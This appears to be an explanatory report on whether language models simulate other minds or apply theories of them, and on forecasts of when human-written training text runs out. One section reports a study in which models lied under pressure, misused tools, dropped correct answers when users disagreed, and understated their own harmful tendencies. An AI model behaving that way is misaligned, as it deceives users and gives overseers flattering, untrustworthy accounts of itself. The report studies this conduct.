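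SimToM helped in most cases, often a great deal. GPT-4 gained little on BigToM, where it had little room to improve and had written the stories itself. To find out which part of the method mattered, Wilf and colleagues varied it with GPT-3.5:

| Method | ToMi | BigToM |
|---|---|---|
| Both steps in a single prompt | 59% | 51% |
| Two prompts, but the first asks for reasoning and not for what the character knows | 32% | 37% |
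| SimToM | 81% | 71% |
| SimToM with three examples of good filtering | 86% | 91% |
| Perfect filtering, by four paid people | 96% | 96% |

Wilf and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking is the main obstacle, and that models could nearly solve these tests if they did it as well as people. This seems right about the tests, but the 96% also reflects how little the second step requires. Once the swap is removed from the story, whole milk is the only milk left, and a model can answer correctly without considering anybody's beliefs. In this case, people did the filtering, which is the step that requires theory of mind.

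A model can also filter a story without simulating anyone. It could apply the rule that people don't know what happened in their absence, the kind of law theory-theory describes. Prompts that state such rules help too. Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023), in *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, gave GPT-4 two worked examples and told it to think step by step. One example explains that Anne doesn't know what is in a dish "because she was not there". With this prompting, GPT-4's accuracy on 16 short scenarios rose from nearly 80% to 100%, compared with 87% for people.

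The gains from SimToM therefore don't show that models simulate minds unprompted. If anything, they suggest that the older models don't, because an instruction to take someone's perspective should make little difference to a model that already does so. The single-prompt version also suggests this, since GPT-3.5 did worse on ToMi when it had to filter the story and answer in response to a single prompt than when it received no special instruction.

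Real simulation also adds information. If you imagine being Maria, you may realize that the last bus leaves soon and she won't want to queue for a refund. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 questions about everyday situations, many of which required adding information in this way. When GPT-3.5 was asked for the perspective of a person who hadn't answered a message, it suggested that the person was busy with schoolwork, which led to the right answer. In other cases it made up details with no basis in the text.

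### Evidence that would separate simulation from theory

A model's mistakes may reveal more about its method than its successes do. If it simulates other minds, its own knowledge should sometimes distort its predictions about them. Nutchanon Yongsatianchot tested GPT-5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini for this effect, in a paper in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence*, edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The test comes from a 2007 study of adults by Birch and Bloom. Alice puts her violin in a blue container and goes out. Her sister moves it to another container, then rearranges all four containers. The reader estimates the chance that Alice will look first in each one.

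Readers of one version are told only that the violin is now in "another container", while readers of the others are told which container. Alice knows equally little in every version, so any difference between the estimates must come from what the reader knows. Adults who knew where the violin was put the chance of Alice looking there 11 percentage points higher. The effect was another 15 points larger if the container now stood where the blue one had been, which gave Alice a plausible reason to look there.

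None of the models showed this pattern. GPT-5 gave the blue container about 100% in every version. GPT-4o-mini gave it only 12–35% and seemed to estimate where the violin might be rather than where Alice would look. That error differs from a leak, because a model that ignores Alice's belief is answering a different question rather than simulating her badly. GPT-4o did better when it was told where the violin was (about 77% for blue) than when it wasn't (43%), which is the reverse of the curse of knowledge.

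GPT-5's answers look more like applying a rule than like human simulation, but a simulation that completely excludes the model's own knowledge could also produce them. GPT-5 may also have recognized the test, since about half of its reasoning traces mentioned published research when Yongsatianchot asked it to predict how people would answer. It predicted that people would give the blue container 80–85%, while they gave it 59–71%. Even if GPT-5's own knowledge clearly leaked into its answers, that would not prove it was simulating, because someone who uses a theory may also assume by default that others know what they know.

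A sharper test would be to ask two models with different knowledge how many adults know each of a thousand obscure facts. If each model overestimated most on the facts that it could recall and the other couldn't, it would probably be basing its estimates on its own knowledge. If both relied on a similar theory of what people know, they should make similar mistakes.

According to simulation theory, you use the same process to make your own choice and to predict Maria's, so a change to that process should affect both. Researchers could also test this in a model by training it to make more cautious choices with money, using no text about other people, and checking whether it then expected Maria to be more cautious as well. To rule out a general shift towards cautious answers, they would need to include people whom the story describes as reckless. The belief probes in earlier studies don't show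 whether a model uses its own decision process to predict what a character will do.

### What models know about their own behaviour

Researchers have already run part of this experiment by testing whether models can predict themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about answers they had not yet given, such as whether the next number they wrote would be odd or even. At first, the models were about as accurate as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new kinds of material from 32.6% to 49.4%.

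To test whether a model knew something about itself that an outsider could not learn, researchers trained it and a second model to predict its behaviour from the same examples. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, even though GPT-4o was generally more capable. In another experiment, further training changed a model's behaviour, and its predictions about itself changed accordingly.

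Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may be simulating themselves. A model would internally compute the answer it would give, then report whether that answer is odd or even. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, object that this would not be introspection in the strong sense, because the model would not need to represent its own internal states as such. The objection is a problem for Goldman's version of simulation theory, which requires introspection, but not for Gordon's. A model that simulated itself would still be running its own process on a hypothetical situation, which is what the second step of simulation requires. But the ability appeared only after special training and failed on longer outputs, such as stories. The experiments also did not test whether a model uses the same process to predict a person.

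Later results conflict. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models' stated judgements about sentences with the probabilities they assigned to those sentences. According to van Duijn and colleagues, a model's judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. But *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its answers help predict its behaviour more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) also argues that models have privileged access to some of their own arbitrary preferences.

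Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes work that may explain part of the conflict. Models predicted other models better the more similar the two were, and had no further advantage in predicting themselves. Simulation could produce this result, since using yourself as a guide to others works best when they are like you. The result could also arise if similar models had learned a shared theory from similar data.

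Blandfort and Pawar (2026) made the broadest comparison in *Strangers to Themselves*, with 12 models and nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure and misusing tools. One test measured how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. The table shows how well different predictions of a model's behaviour correlated with what it did.

| Basis of the prediction | Average correlation |
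|---|---|
| The model's answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's answers about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

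If the models simulated themselves, they should have done better on questions about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, not a model of themselves. The models also reported harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points less often for themselves than for AI agents in general. This is hard to reconcile with simulation, which would reproduce harmful behaviour too.

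These results don't refute Binder and colleagues. A model can predict whether its next number will be odd with one short computation, but predicting how often it will give in to pressure requires an estimate over many conversations. People may likewise know what they would order in a restaurant but misjudge how often they interrupt others. Still, the models seem to answer broad questions about their own conduct mostly from general knowledge. If they don't draw on their own processing to predict their own behavior, there is less reason to think they do so to predict Maria's.

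### Two systems, or neither

People may use both simulation and theory. You can't simulate Maria until you know what she has seen, and you may need a theory to work that out. In 2009, the psychologists Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill proposed a different division, between a fast but limited system and a slow, flexible one that takes effort. Van Duijn and colleagues assign simulation to the fast system and theory to the slow one, but the two divisions need not match, because a fast system could consist of a few simple rules about who has seen what.

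Van der Meulen and colleagues use the example of a coworker who asks you to open a window. You get up automatically, as people do when someone asks politely. You start to wonder why they asked you only when you notice that they are sitting closer to the window.

The fast system can be loosely compared to a model's immediate prediction of the next word, and the slow one to the reasoning that some models write out before answering, but a model uses the same network for both. The two-systems account also drew support from the infant findings, which researchers have mostly failed to repeat.

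Van Duijn and colleagues doubt that any of these accounts helps to describe language models. A model may instead have learned many local patterns. They report that Nikankin and colleagues (2025) found this in arithmetic, where models relied on many narrow rules of thumb rather than a general method. OLMo 2's uneven handling of John's and Mary's beliefs would fit this description.

A program can achieve a lot with such patterns. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe one that learned a negotiation game, Coloured Trails, from records of human play and did about as well as an earlier program that explicitly reasoned about the other player's mind. The chess program Maia, which learned from human games, predicts a person's next move about half the time in positions with several sensible options, without representing what that person is thinking. Neither program needed a theory of minds or a mind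 of its own, although both worked within the fixed rules of a game.

More fundamentally, the human categories of theory and simulation may not fit a base model. They differ on whether people use the same process to make their own decisions and to predict other people's, and a base model only predicts. It uses one network for every character, which resembles simulation, but everything in that network is knowledge about how people write and act, which resembles a theory. The distinction may fit an assistant better, because post-training gives it a fairly stable character whose choices researchers can compare with its predictions about others.

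### What more pre-training would have to change

To simulate others as people do, a model would need a decision process of its own that stays much the same across texts. Pre-training discourages this. A model with a fixed tendency to ask for refunds would be bad at predicting letters from people who never complain, which would increase its training loss. More text includes more kinds of writers, so a fixed character would increase the loss further. Post-training is more likely to produce a stable character, but that isn't enough for self-simulation. Blandfort and Pawar found that frontier models from three companies were better at predicting how AI assistants behave in general, but not detectably better at identifying their own tendencies.

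Further pre-training could more plausibly produce a weaker kind of simulation, in which a model uses the same machinery to continue "I went back for my umbrella" and to predict that Maria will go back for hers. Diaries and letters show people's decisions from the inside, while novels and news reports often show the same kinds of decisions from the outside. A model with limited capacity would save parameters by handling both in the same way. Larger models might do this better, or they might have enough capacity to handle the two separately, so it is unclear whether more scale would help.

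Researchers could test whether more scale would let models simulate minds by using OLMo 2 checkpoints saved before post-training. At each checkpoint, they would alter the internal activations behind the model's predictions about a first-person narrator's choices, and measure how much its predictions about other characters also changed. If the two sets of predictions became more closely linked during training, even in stories with unfamiliar plots, more text would be moving the model towards simulation. This link would satisfy Heal's version of the theory only if the results also resembled human reasoning. On the view that simulating disappointment requires the capacity to feel it, no amount of text would be enough.

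## How much human text there is and when it runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known forecast of when developers will run out of new text for pre-training. It comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that studies trends in AI. A 2024 version of the paper changed the method and most of the numbers, which moved the most likely date from 2024 to 2028. Both versions estimate the year when the largest training sets will be as large as the stock of text.

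### The text on the public web

Nobody has a list of all web pages, so for the 2024 version Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's index, the collection of pages that its search engine can return. They measured the share of pages containing each of 100 words in a large sample of web pages, then looked up how many results Google reports for each word. If a word appears on 1% of the pages in the sample and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should contain about 250 billion pages. The estimates varied widely across the 100 words, with a median of 250 billion pages, a mean of 330 billion and a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

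A page contains about 7,000 bytes of text on average, and a token takes up about four bytes. This gives

250 billion pages × 7,000 bytes ÷ 4 bytes per token ≈ 440 trillion tokens

The paper's median is somewhat higher, at 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Villalobos and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it probably comes from the skewed page count. A few words implied a very large index, which raised the mean to 330 billion pages. That many pages would hold nearly 580 trillion tokens, and 510 trillion lies between this result and the lower one. The top of the range corresponds to 1.2 trillion pages, so most of the uncertainty seems to come from the number of pages.

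This estimate of the size of Google's index depends on some debatable choices. The researchers used Google's programming interface, which reports about twice as many results as its ordinary search page. Their sample may also contain too much English. About 45% of the pages in Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, are in English, but one estimate for the whole web is 20%. If 20% is right, the index could be up to 2.25 times larger than they calculated.

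A great deal of writing never reaches the public web. The researchers roughly estimate that Facebook's users alone produce about 10 trillion tokens a year. They think closed platforms as a group hold around a quadrillion tokens (a thousand trillion), that messaging apps hold about as many, and that adding both to a high estimate for the web could bring the total to three quadrillion. They leave this text out of the forecast because training on private messages would seriously violate privacy, much of the text is probably low quality, and it belongs to several competing companies.

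### How much of it developers can use

Much of the web consists of copied pages, advertisements and spam. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 to 40% of web text is good enough for training once developers have removed the duplicates. Developers can also train on the good part for several epochs, or complete passes, which makes it worth at most about five times as much as a single pass. The effective stock is therefore

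effective stock = text on the web × share that is good enough × value of repetition

*Will we run out of data?*, Epoch AI's summary of the 2024 version of the paper, says that training on the same text more than once effectively enlarges the stock of text by a factor of 2 to 5. The table shows the results for different assumptions.

| Assumptions | Text on the web | Share good enough | Value of repetition | Effective stock |
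|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 510 trillion | 10% | 2 | 102 trillion |
| Middling | 510 trillion | 20% | 4 | 408 trillion |
| Optimistic | 510 trillion | 40% | 5 | 1,020 trillion |

The extremes nearly match Epoch AI's range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. The paper's central estimate is about 400 trillion tokens, but the summary rounds it to "on the order of 300 trillion". Changing the repetition factor in the middle row from 4 to 3 would give the lower figure.

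The effective stock counts some text several times. Without these repeats, the amount of text that is good enough is much smaller, between 51 trillion and 204 trillion tokens under these assumptions.

### When training sets catch up

In 2024 the largest training sets held about 10 trillion tokens, and they were growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, they would pass 400 trillion tokens during 2028:

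| Year | Largest training set | Share of a stock of 400 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10 trillion | 2.5% |
| 2025 | 24 trillion | 6% |
| 2026 | 58 trillion | 14% |
| 2027 | 138 trillion | 35% |
| 2028 | 332 trillion | 83% |
| 2029 | 796 trillion | 199% |

Villalobos and colleagues combined this kind of extrapolation with a projection of how much text developers would need as their computing power grew, and allowed for uncertainty in both. Their median estimate is also 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

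The date when human text runs out depends little on the size of the stock. At 2.4-fold annual growth, demand doubles every nine or ten months, so a second web as large as the first would delay that date by less than a year. For the same reason, the researchers estimate that the vast amount of text on closed platforms and in private messages would add only about a year and a half. The web's growth also makes little difference. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, put it at about 7% a year in Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?*, compared with 200% for the data used in training.

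How fast demand grows matters much more. In the 2022 version, training sets were doubling only every 15.8 months, or growing about 1.7-fold a year. At that pace, they would take seven years to go from 10 trillion tokens to 400 trillion, and the stock would last until 2031.

### Computing power and the size of the model

Researchers measure the computing power used in training in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Training takes about six of these for each parameter and each token, so a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens needs

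*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

In compute-optimal training, which gets the best model from a given amount of computing power, a developer uses about 20 tokens per parameter. Then *N* = *D*/20, and the formula becomes *C* = 0.3 × *D*². Training on 400 trillion tokens (4 × 10¹⁴) would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP and produce a model with 20 trillion parameters. In 2024, Epoch AI expected the largest training runs to reach this amount of compute in 2028.

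Many developers use more text than this because they also have to pay to run the model. Each token a model produces takes about two operations per parameter, so a smaller model costs less to run. Training a small model on extra text, which researchers call overtraining, costs more at first but can save money overall if the model has many users.

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 214 per parameter. With the same computing power, compute-optimal training would have produced a model with about 230 billion parameters from 4.6 trillion tokens. Meta used more than three times as much text to get a model less than a third of the size. If a developer multiplies the number of tokens per parameter by *k* without changing the computing power, the amount of text grows by a factor of the square root of *k*.

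Villalobos and colleagues estimated how far overtraining might go by calculating which model size and amount of text would be most profitable for a developer. The answer ranged from almost no overtraining to about 100-fold, depending on how strongly customers respond to price and quality. The years in the table are Epoch AI's, and the middle column comes from applying the formula to a stock of 400 trillion tokens.

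| Tokens per parameter | Computing power at which the text runs out | Year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (compute-optimal) | 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2028 |
| 100 (5-fold overtraining) | 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP | 2027 |
| 2,000 (100-fold overtraining) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2025 |

The last row shows how much the forecast depends on its assumptions, but the outcome it describes seems unlikely. Llama 3 was overtrained only about 11-fold, and no developer has disclosed a training set of 400 trillion tokens.

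### What changed after the 2022 version

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues divided text into two kinds and estimated when developers would run out of each. For high-quality text, they added up digitized books (0.6–1.8 trillion words), scientific papers (0.6–1 trillion) and public computer code (0.3–4.2 trillion). These sources made up 30 to 50% of the training sets that developers then considered good, and selected web pages made up most of the rest. From that share, they estimated a total stock of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens, which they expected developers to use up around the middle of 2024.

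They estimate that the stock of low-quality text is between 69 trillion and 71,000 trillion words. Reaching the upper end would require people all over the world to record their phone calls, messages and meetings. The stock would last until about 2032 if training sets keep growing as they have in the past, or until about 2040 if their growth instead follows projected computing power.

According to Epoch AI, two findings from 2023 made the separation obsolete. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training material than collections of books and papers, which increased the estimate of good text about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that models can train on the same text several times without much loss. Together these findings raise the old estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, which accounts for most of the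 increase.

The old forecast came true in one sense, because Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words, which is more than the central estimate of all the high-quality text in existence. But developers kept enlarging their training sets by using a larger share of web pages. The researchers had assumed that a good training set needs a fixed share of books, papers and code, so a shortage of these would limit its total size.

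In April 2024, Stanford's AI Index Report still relied on an outdated Epoch forecast to say that companies could run out of text within months. Semafor reported the same week that Epoch had already revised the forecast and expected enough public text for another five or six years.

### What "high quality" means

The 2022 version defined high-quality text as text that had passed some test of usefulness. For example, reviewers check scientific papers, Wikipedia's editors correct articles over many years, and forum users vote for links they find interesting. This definition helps a developer choose between sources, but it helps little with the billions of web pages that nobody has reviewed.

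To judge text, developers now tend to filter the same pages in several ways, train a small model on each version and compare the models' test scores. The best filter therefore depends on the tests. A filter chosen for its scores on science questions might keep lecture notes and discard a forum thread in which two sisters argue about who knew of a surprise party, although the thread contains more about what people believe. Villalobos and colleagues likewise note that the right data depend on which skills a developer wants a model to have.

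A stricter filter leaves better text but less of it, so the developer has to start repeating it sooner. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained first on 10 trillion tokens of broadly selected text, then on another trillion tokens from the same collection after much stricter filtering. Either filter could be called "good enough", and the choice between them considerably changes the stock of usable text. In the forecast, counting 40% of the web as usable instead of 10% delays the date when text runs out by about 19 months.

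Filters can also reject text for reasons unrelated to its usefulness. Dodge and colleagues found that the filters for C4, a widely used collection of web pages, had removed a disproportionate amount of text associated with minorities (cited in Islam and Zaman, 2026, *What Carries Forward?*).

Outsiders can hardly compare companies' filters because the companies say so little about them. Islam and Zaman checked the documentation of 41 models or groups of models against 24 criteria for openness about pre-training. For 27 of these entries, the developers had released the model but not the means to reproduce it. Only ten of the 27 had documentation that adequately described how the developers had processed the text, and none had documentation that adequately described what kinds of material the text contained. To agree on a measure of quality, researchers would need to test different filters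 on the same models and range of tasks, but most of the filters are secret.

### Training sets since 2024

The table compares training sets that developers have used since the 2024 forecast. All figures except the last come from a list compiled by Epoch AI.

| Date | Model | Developer | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Llama 3 70B | Meta | 15 trillion |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | Alibaba | 18 trillion |
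| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | 15 trillion |
| April 2025 | Llama 4 | Meta | 30 trillion |
| April 2025 | Qwen3-235B | Alibaba | 36 trillion |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 16 trillion |
| August 2025 | GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | 23 trillion |
| July 2026 | Solar Open 2 | Upstage | 12 trillion |

At first, the largest training sets grew faster than forecast. Qwen3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens, well above the 24 trillion expected for 2025. But Solar Open 2 used only a fifth of the 58 trillion expected for 2026. It is a poor guide to the largest training sets, and its developers started from the parameters of an earlier model, so its token count leaves out the text used to train that model.

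Epoch AI also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, but this figure is doubtful. Epoch lists 23 trillion for a smaller model that OpenAI released on the same day, and gives no reason for the difference. If the 150 trillion figure were right, the forecast would have been far too cautious.

Even a reliable count does not show how much human text a developer has used. Llama 4 also learned from images, and developers may repeat text or add text written by other models. Islam and Zaman found that 37 of their 41 entries adequately disclosed the size of the training data, but only three adequately disclosed the mix of subjects and only two the mix of languages. Their audit covered only downloadable models, so it left out the more secretive commercial systems.

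OpenMined's *No, AI hasn't run out of data* disputes Elon Musk's claim that AI companies have exhausted all human data and the remark by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that the world has reached "peak data". The disclosed numbers do not support Musk's claim, since Qwen3's training set was only 9% of the effective stock. Sutskever's remark is easier to defend. If Alibaba did not repeat any text, Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens could be about a third of all the distinct text of good enough quality, or 70% under the strictest assumption about quality. Developers presumably use the best and most accessible text first, so what remains may be less useful.

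Epoch AI's later publications give faster growth rates than the 2024 forecast, though they cover different sets of models. *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, puts the recent growth of training sets at 2.7-fold a year, and the Epoch AI list gives 3.7-fold for language models. Starting from Qwen3, training sets would reach 400 trillion tokens in early 2028 at 2.4-fold growth, in autumn 2027 at 2.7-fold and in early 2027 at 3.7-fold. But at these rates the largest training set would already hold between about 130 trillion and 240 trillion tokens in October 2026, and nobody has disclosed one close to that size, so either growth has slowed or the largest training sets are secret.

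Figures for computing power leave the same uncertainty about when the text will run out. In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If all of that computing power had gone into compute-optimal pre-training, the run would have needed about 41 trillion tokens, a tenth of the stock. Using the whole stock would take 100 times as much computing power. Epoch estimates that computing power grows about fivefold a year, so a hundredfold increase would take just under three years. Counting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, that again gives 2028, but more than a year after the release there was still no larger known run.

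*Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, attributes a pause in the growth of pre-training to a shortage of chips and to cheaper ways of improving models. An Epoch researcher told the site that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4's, would occupy at least 200,000 chips, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000 in total. Each year that training sets don't grow delays the date when text runs out by about a year, so a pause can easily shift that date more than any error in the estimated stock of text.

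*AI in 2030* similarly says that human-written text might run out by 2030, but that data of all kinds would not. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, from 2024, estimated that text, images, video and sound together would provide the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The low end is no larger than the effective stock of text in the 2024 forecast.

### Blocked crawlers and machine-written pages

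Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and copy what they find. Many publishers now ask AI companies not to crawl their sites, usually through a file called robots.txt, but still allow Google's search crawler so that readers can find them. Villalobos and colleagues based their estimate on Google's index, so the estimate includes pages that AI developers may not be allowed to collect.

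Blocking would have to be very widespread to change the date much. Removing a quarter of the stock would make the text run out about four months earlier, and removing half would make it run out nine or ten months earlier. The loss of quality could matter more than the loss of quantity, because newspapers and other publishers with professional editors have the most to gain from charging for access. Blocking mainly affects text published after the block, because developers keep the copies they already have. Crawlers can also ignore a block, and some developers pay for a licence to use the newer text.

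Machine-written pages make the web larger without adding human text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a figure of 100 billion words a day for the output of OpenAI's models alone. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, more than Qwen3's entire training set. At that rate, OpenAI's models would produce as much text as the entire indexed web in about 11 years. Most of this text goes to individual users and may never appear on a public page, so the figure is an upper limit on how much these models add to the web.

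If machines produced all of the web's growth since 2024, the stock of human text would stay flat instead of growing by 7% a year. It would run out only about four months sooner, because the forecast depends little on new text. Telling human and machine text apart is a greater difficulty. A page saved before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 was very likely written by a person, but developers often can't be sure about a page they collect today. A strict filter for machine text would also remove many pages that people wrote, while a lenient one would count many machine-written pages as human.

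## What the text limit does to scaling and to theory of mind

If new human text runs out around 2028, developers can still build larger models and train them for longer. How much this would help depends on how much of a model's error comes from having too few parameters and how much from too little text. Researchers estimate this with scaling laws, formulas that they fit to many small training runs and then use to predict the results of larger ones. The best known is the Chinchilla law, from a 2022 paper by Hoffmann and colleagues:

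*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *L* is the loss, the model's average penalty per token on text it has not seen before, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain the three terms in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*. *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because the next word is rarely certain. The term with *N* is the loss from having too small a model, and the term with *D* is the loss from having too little text. If the amount of training text stops growing, the term with *D* stops shrinking, however large the model becomes.

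Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated the constants for C4, the collection of filtered web pages:

*L* = 1.87 + 521 / *N*^0.353 + 1488 / *D*^0.353

The loss here uses natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 1.44 units of the penalty defined at the start. The table applies the formula to four imaginary models.

| Parameters | Tokens | Cost of too few parameters | Cost of too little text | Predicted loss |
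|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 1 trillion | 0.087 | 0.086 | 2.04 |
| 500 billion | 1 trillion | 0.039 | 0.086 | 2.00 |
| 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 0.017 | 0.086 | 1.97 |
| 500 billion | 10 trillion | 0.039 | 0.038 | 1.95 |

The last two models take the same computing power to train, a hundred times as much as the first, but the one trained on more text has the lower loss. Even an infinitely large model trained on one trillion tokens would only get down to a loss of 1.96.

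The formula suggests that the largest models have little left to gain by the time the text runs out. With 400 trillion tokens and 20 trillion parameters, the limits on data and model size would each add about 0.01 to the loss. This extrapolates very far from much smaller models. The loss is also an average over all tokens, so a model could come this close to the minimum and still get rare situations wrong.

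### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 9 billion parameters, to find out what repeated text is worth. They assumed that each repetition is worth a fixed fraction of the one before. Adding up the repetitions gives, to a close approximation,

*D*′ = *U* + *U* × *R*\* × (1 − e^(−*R*/*R*\*))

where *U* is the number of distinct tokens, *R* is the number of epochs after the first, and *D*′ is the amount of fresh text that would have the same effect. Their experiments gave a value of 15.39 for the constant *R*\*. With four epochs, *R* is 3, so

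*D*′ / *U* = 1 + 15.39 × (1 − e^(−3/15.39)) ≈ 3.73

Four epochs are therefore worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text. The value of further repetition falls off quickly:

| Epochs | Worth in epochs of fresh text |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97 |
| 4 | 3.73 |
| 8 | 6.6 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 64 | 16.1 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens.

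Developers can't postpone the date when text runs out by repeating it, because Villalobos and colleagues already counted repetition in the effective stock. They assumed it could multiply the stock by at most 5, which takes between five and six epochs under this law, because they thought that going much further would waste computing power. Sixteen epochs would roughly double that multiplier, but training sets grow 2.4-fold a year, so the extra would last only about ten months.

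The law also assumes that repetition never does harm. Muennighoff and colleagues left out runs in which the loss rose again because the model had overfitted, meaning that it had learned its particular texts at the expense of predicting new ones. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of smaller models and found that each further epoch did more damage than the last, especially when the model was large and the text scarce. In the simplest version of their law, repeated tokens count as fresh ones, but the loss also includes a penalty:

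penalty = *P* × *R* × *N* / *U*

where *P* is a constant that depends on how the developer trains the model.

The two laws lead to different advice. Muennighoff and colleagues recommend spending extra computing power on more epochs rather than on more parameters, while Lovelace and colleagues recommend a larger model and fewer epochs once the computing power passes a certain level. Lovelace and colleagues tested this by training the models that each law recommended. With 500 million distinct tokens and the larger of two computing budgets, the older law called for 950 million parameters and seven epochs, and theirs for 2.2 billion parameters and three epochs. The larger model predicted new text better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 19.3. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.)

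The newer advice is more favorable to theory of mind, since larger models did better on the false-belief passages. But repeating data doesn't add variety. If a training set contains only 50 stories in which three characters each miss a different event, training for four epochs shows the model the same 50 stories four times. The model may memorize who was mistaken in each story without learning why.

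### Getting more out of the same text

In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens and unlimited computing power. Some languages already face a similar shortage. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection leaves around 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian.

Kim and colleagues found that, with the usual settings, training for too many epochs or using too many parameters made the model worse. Two old techniques, weight decay and ensembling, helped. Weight decay shrinks the parameters slightly at every training step, which makes memorizing harder. Their largest models did best with about 30 times the usual amount. For ensembling, they trained several models on the same text from different random starting points and averaged their predictions.

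They project that, with enough models of sufficient size, these techniques would do as well as ordinary training on 5.17 times as much text. They trained an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and it matched ordinary training on 3.75 times as much text. Ordinary training could repeat its text in this comparison, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

A fivefold saving on the whole stock of text would delay its exhaustion by almost two years, but would take an enormous amount of compute. Each of the five models had 140 times the compute-optimal number of parameters for 200 million tokens. At the same ratio, 100 trillion distinct tokens would require five models with 700 trillion parameters each. Kim and colleagues also trained a single small model on text generated by an ensemble of eight, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage. The small model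 takes little compute to run, but the developer must first train all eight models in the ensemble. The models that Kim and colleagues trained from scratch used at most 1.6 billion distinct tokens, so the size of the saving at the scale of the web is uncertain.

Later work supports both techniques. Lovelace and colleagues found that strong weight decay reduced their overfitting penalty by about 70%. Yang and Miao (2026) report in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* that averaging several models' predictions delays the point at which further epochs become harmful. An ensemble can also do better than one larger model with the same overall budget.

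These studies measure success mainly by loss on web text. Kim and colleagues also used three sets of questions about everyday physics and school science, and Muennighoff and colleagues used 19 general language tasks. None of these results show whether a model that learns more from the same text also gets better at tracking what others believe.

### Text written by models

Developers can also have one model write training text for another. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), Kim, Kotha and colleagues again started with 200 million tokens of web text. They had Llama 3.1 8B rewrite each page up to 32 times in the style of a Wikipedia article, then trained a small model on both the original pages and the rewrites. To check that the model had not just learned to imitate Llama, they measured its loss on ordinary web text.

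| Added text | Equivalent increase in real text |
|---|---|
| 32 rewritten versions of each page, shuffled | 1.48-fold |
| The same versions, joined into one long document with the original | 1.64-fold |
| The original page with 32 inserted explanations of how each part leads to the next | 1.80-fold |

The gain from shuffled versions levelled off at about 32 per page. An 80% increase in the stock of text would delay its exhaustion by about eight months.

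The result depends on more human text than the 200 million tokens, because Llama had already learned from trillions of tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from knowledge that was not in the 200 million. Kim and colleagues think this explains only part of the improvement. They expect a model to benefit from rewriting its own training text too, but they did not train a generator from scratch to test this.

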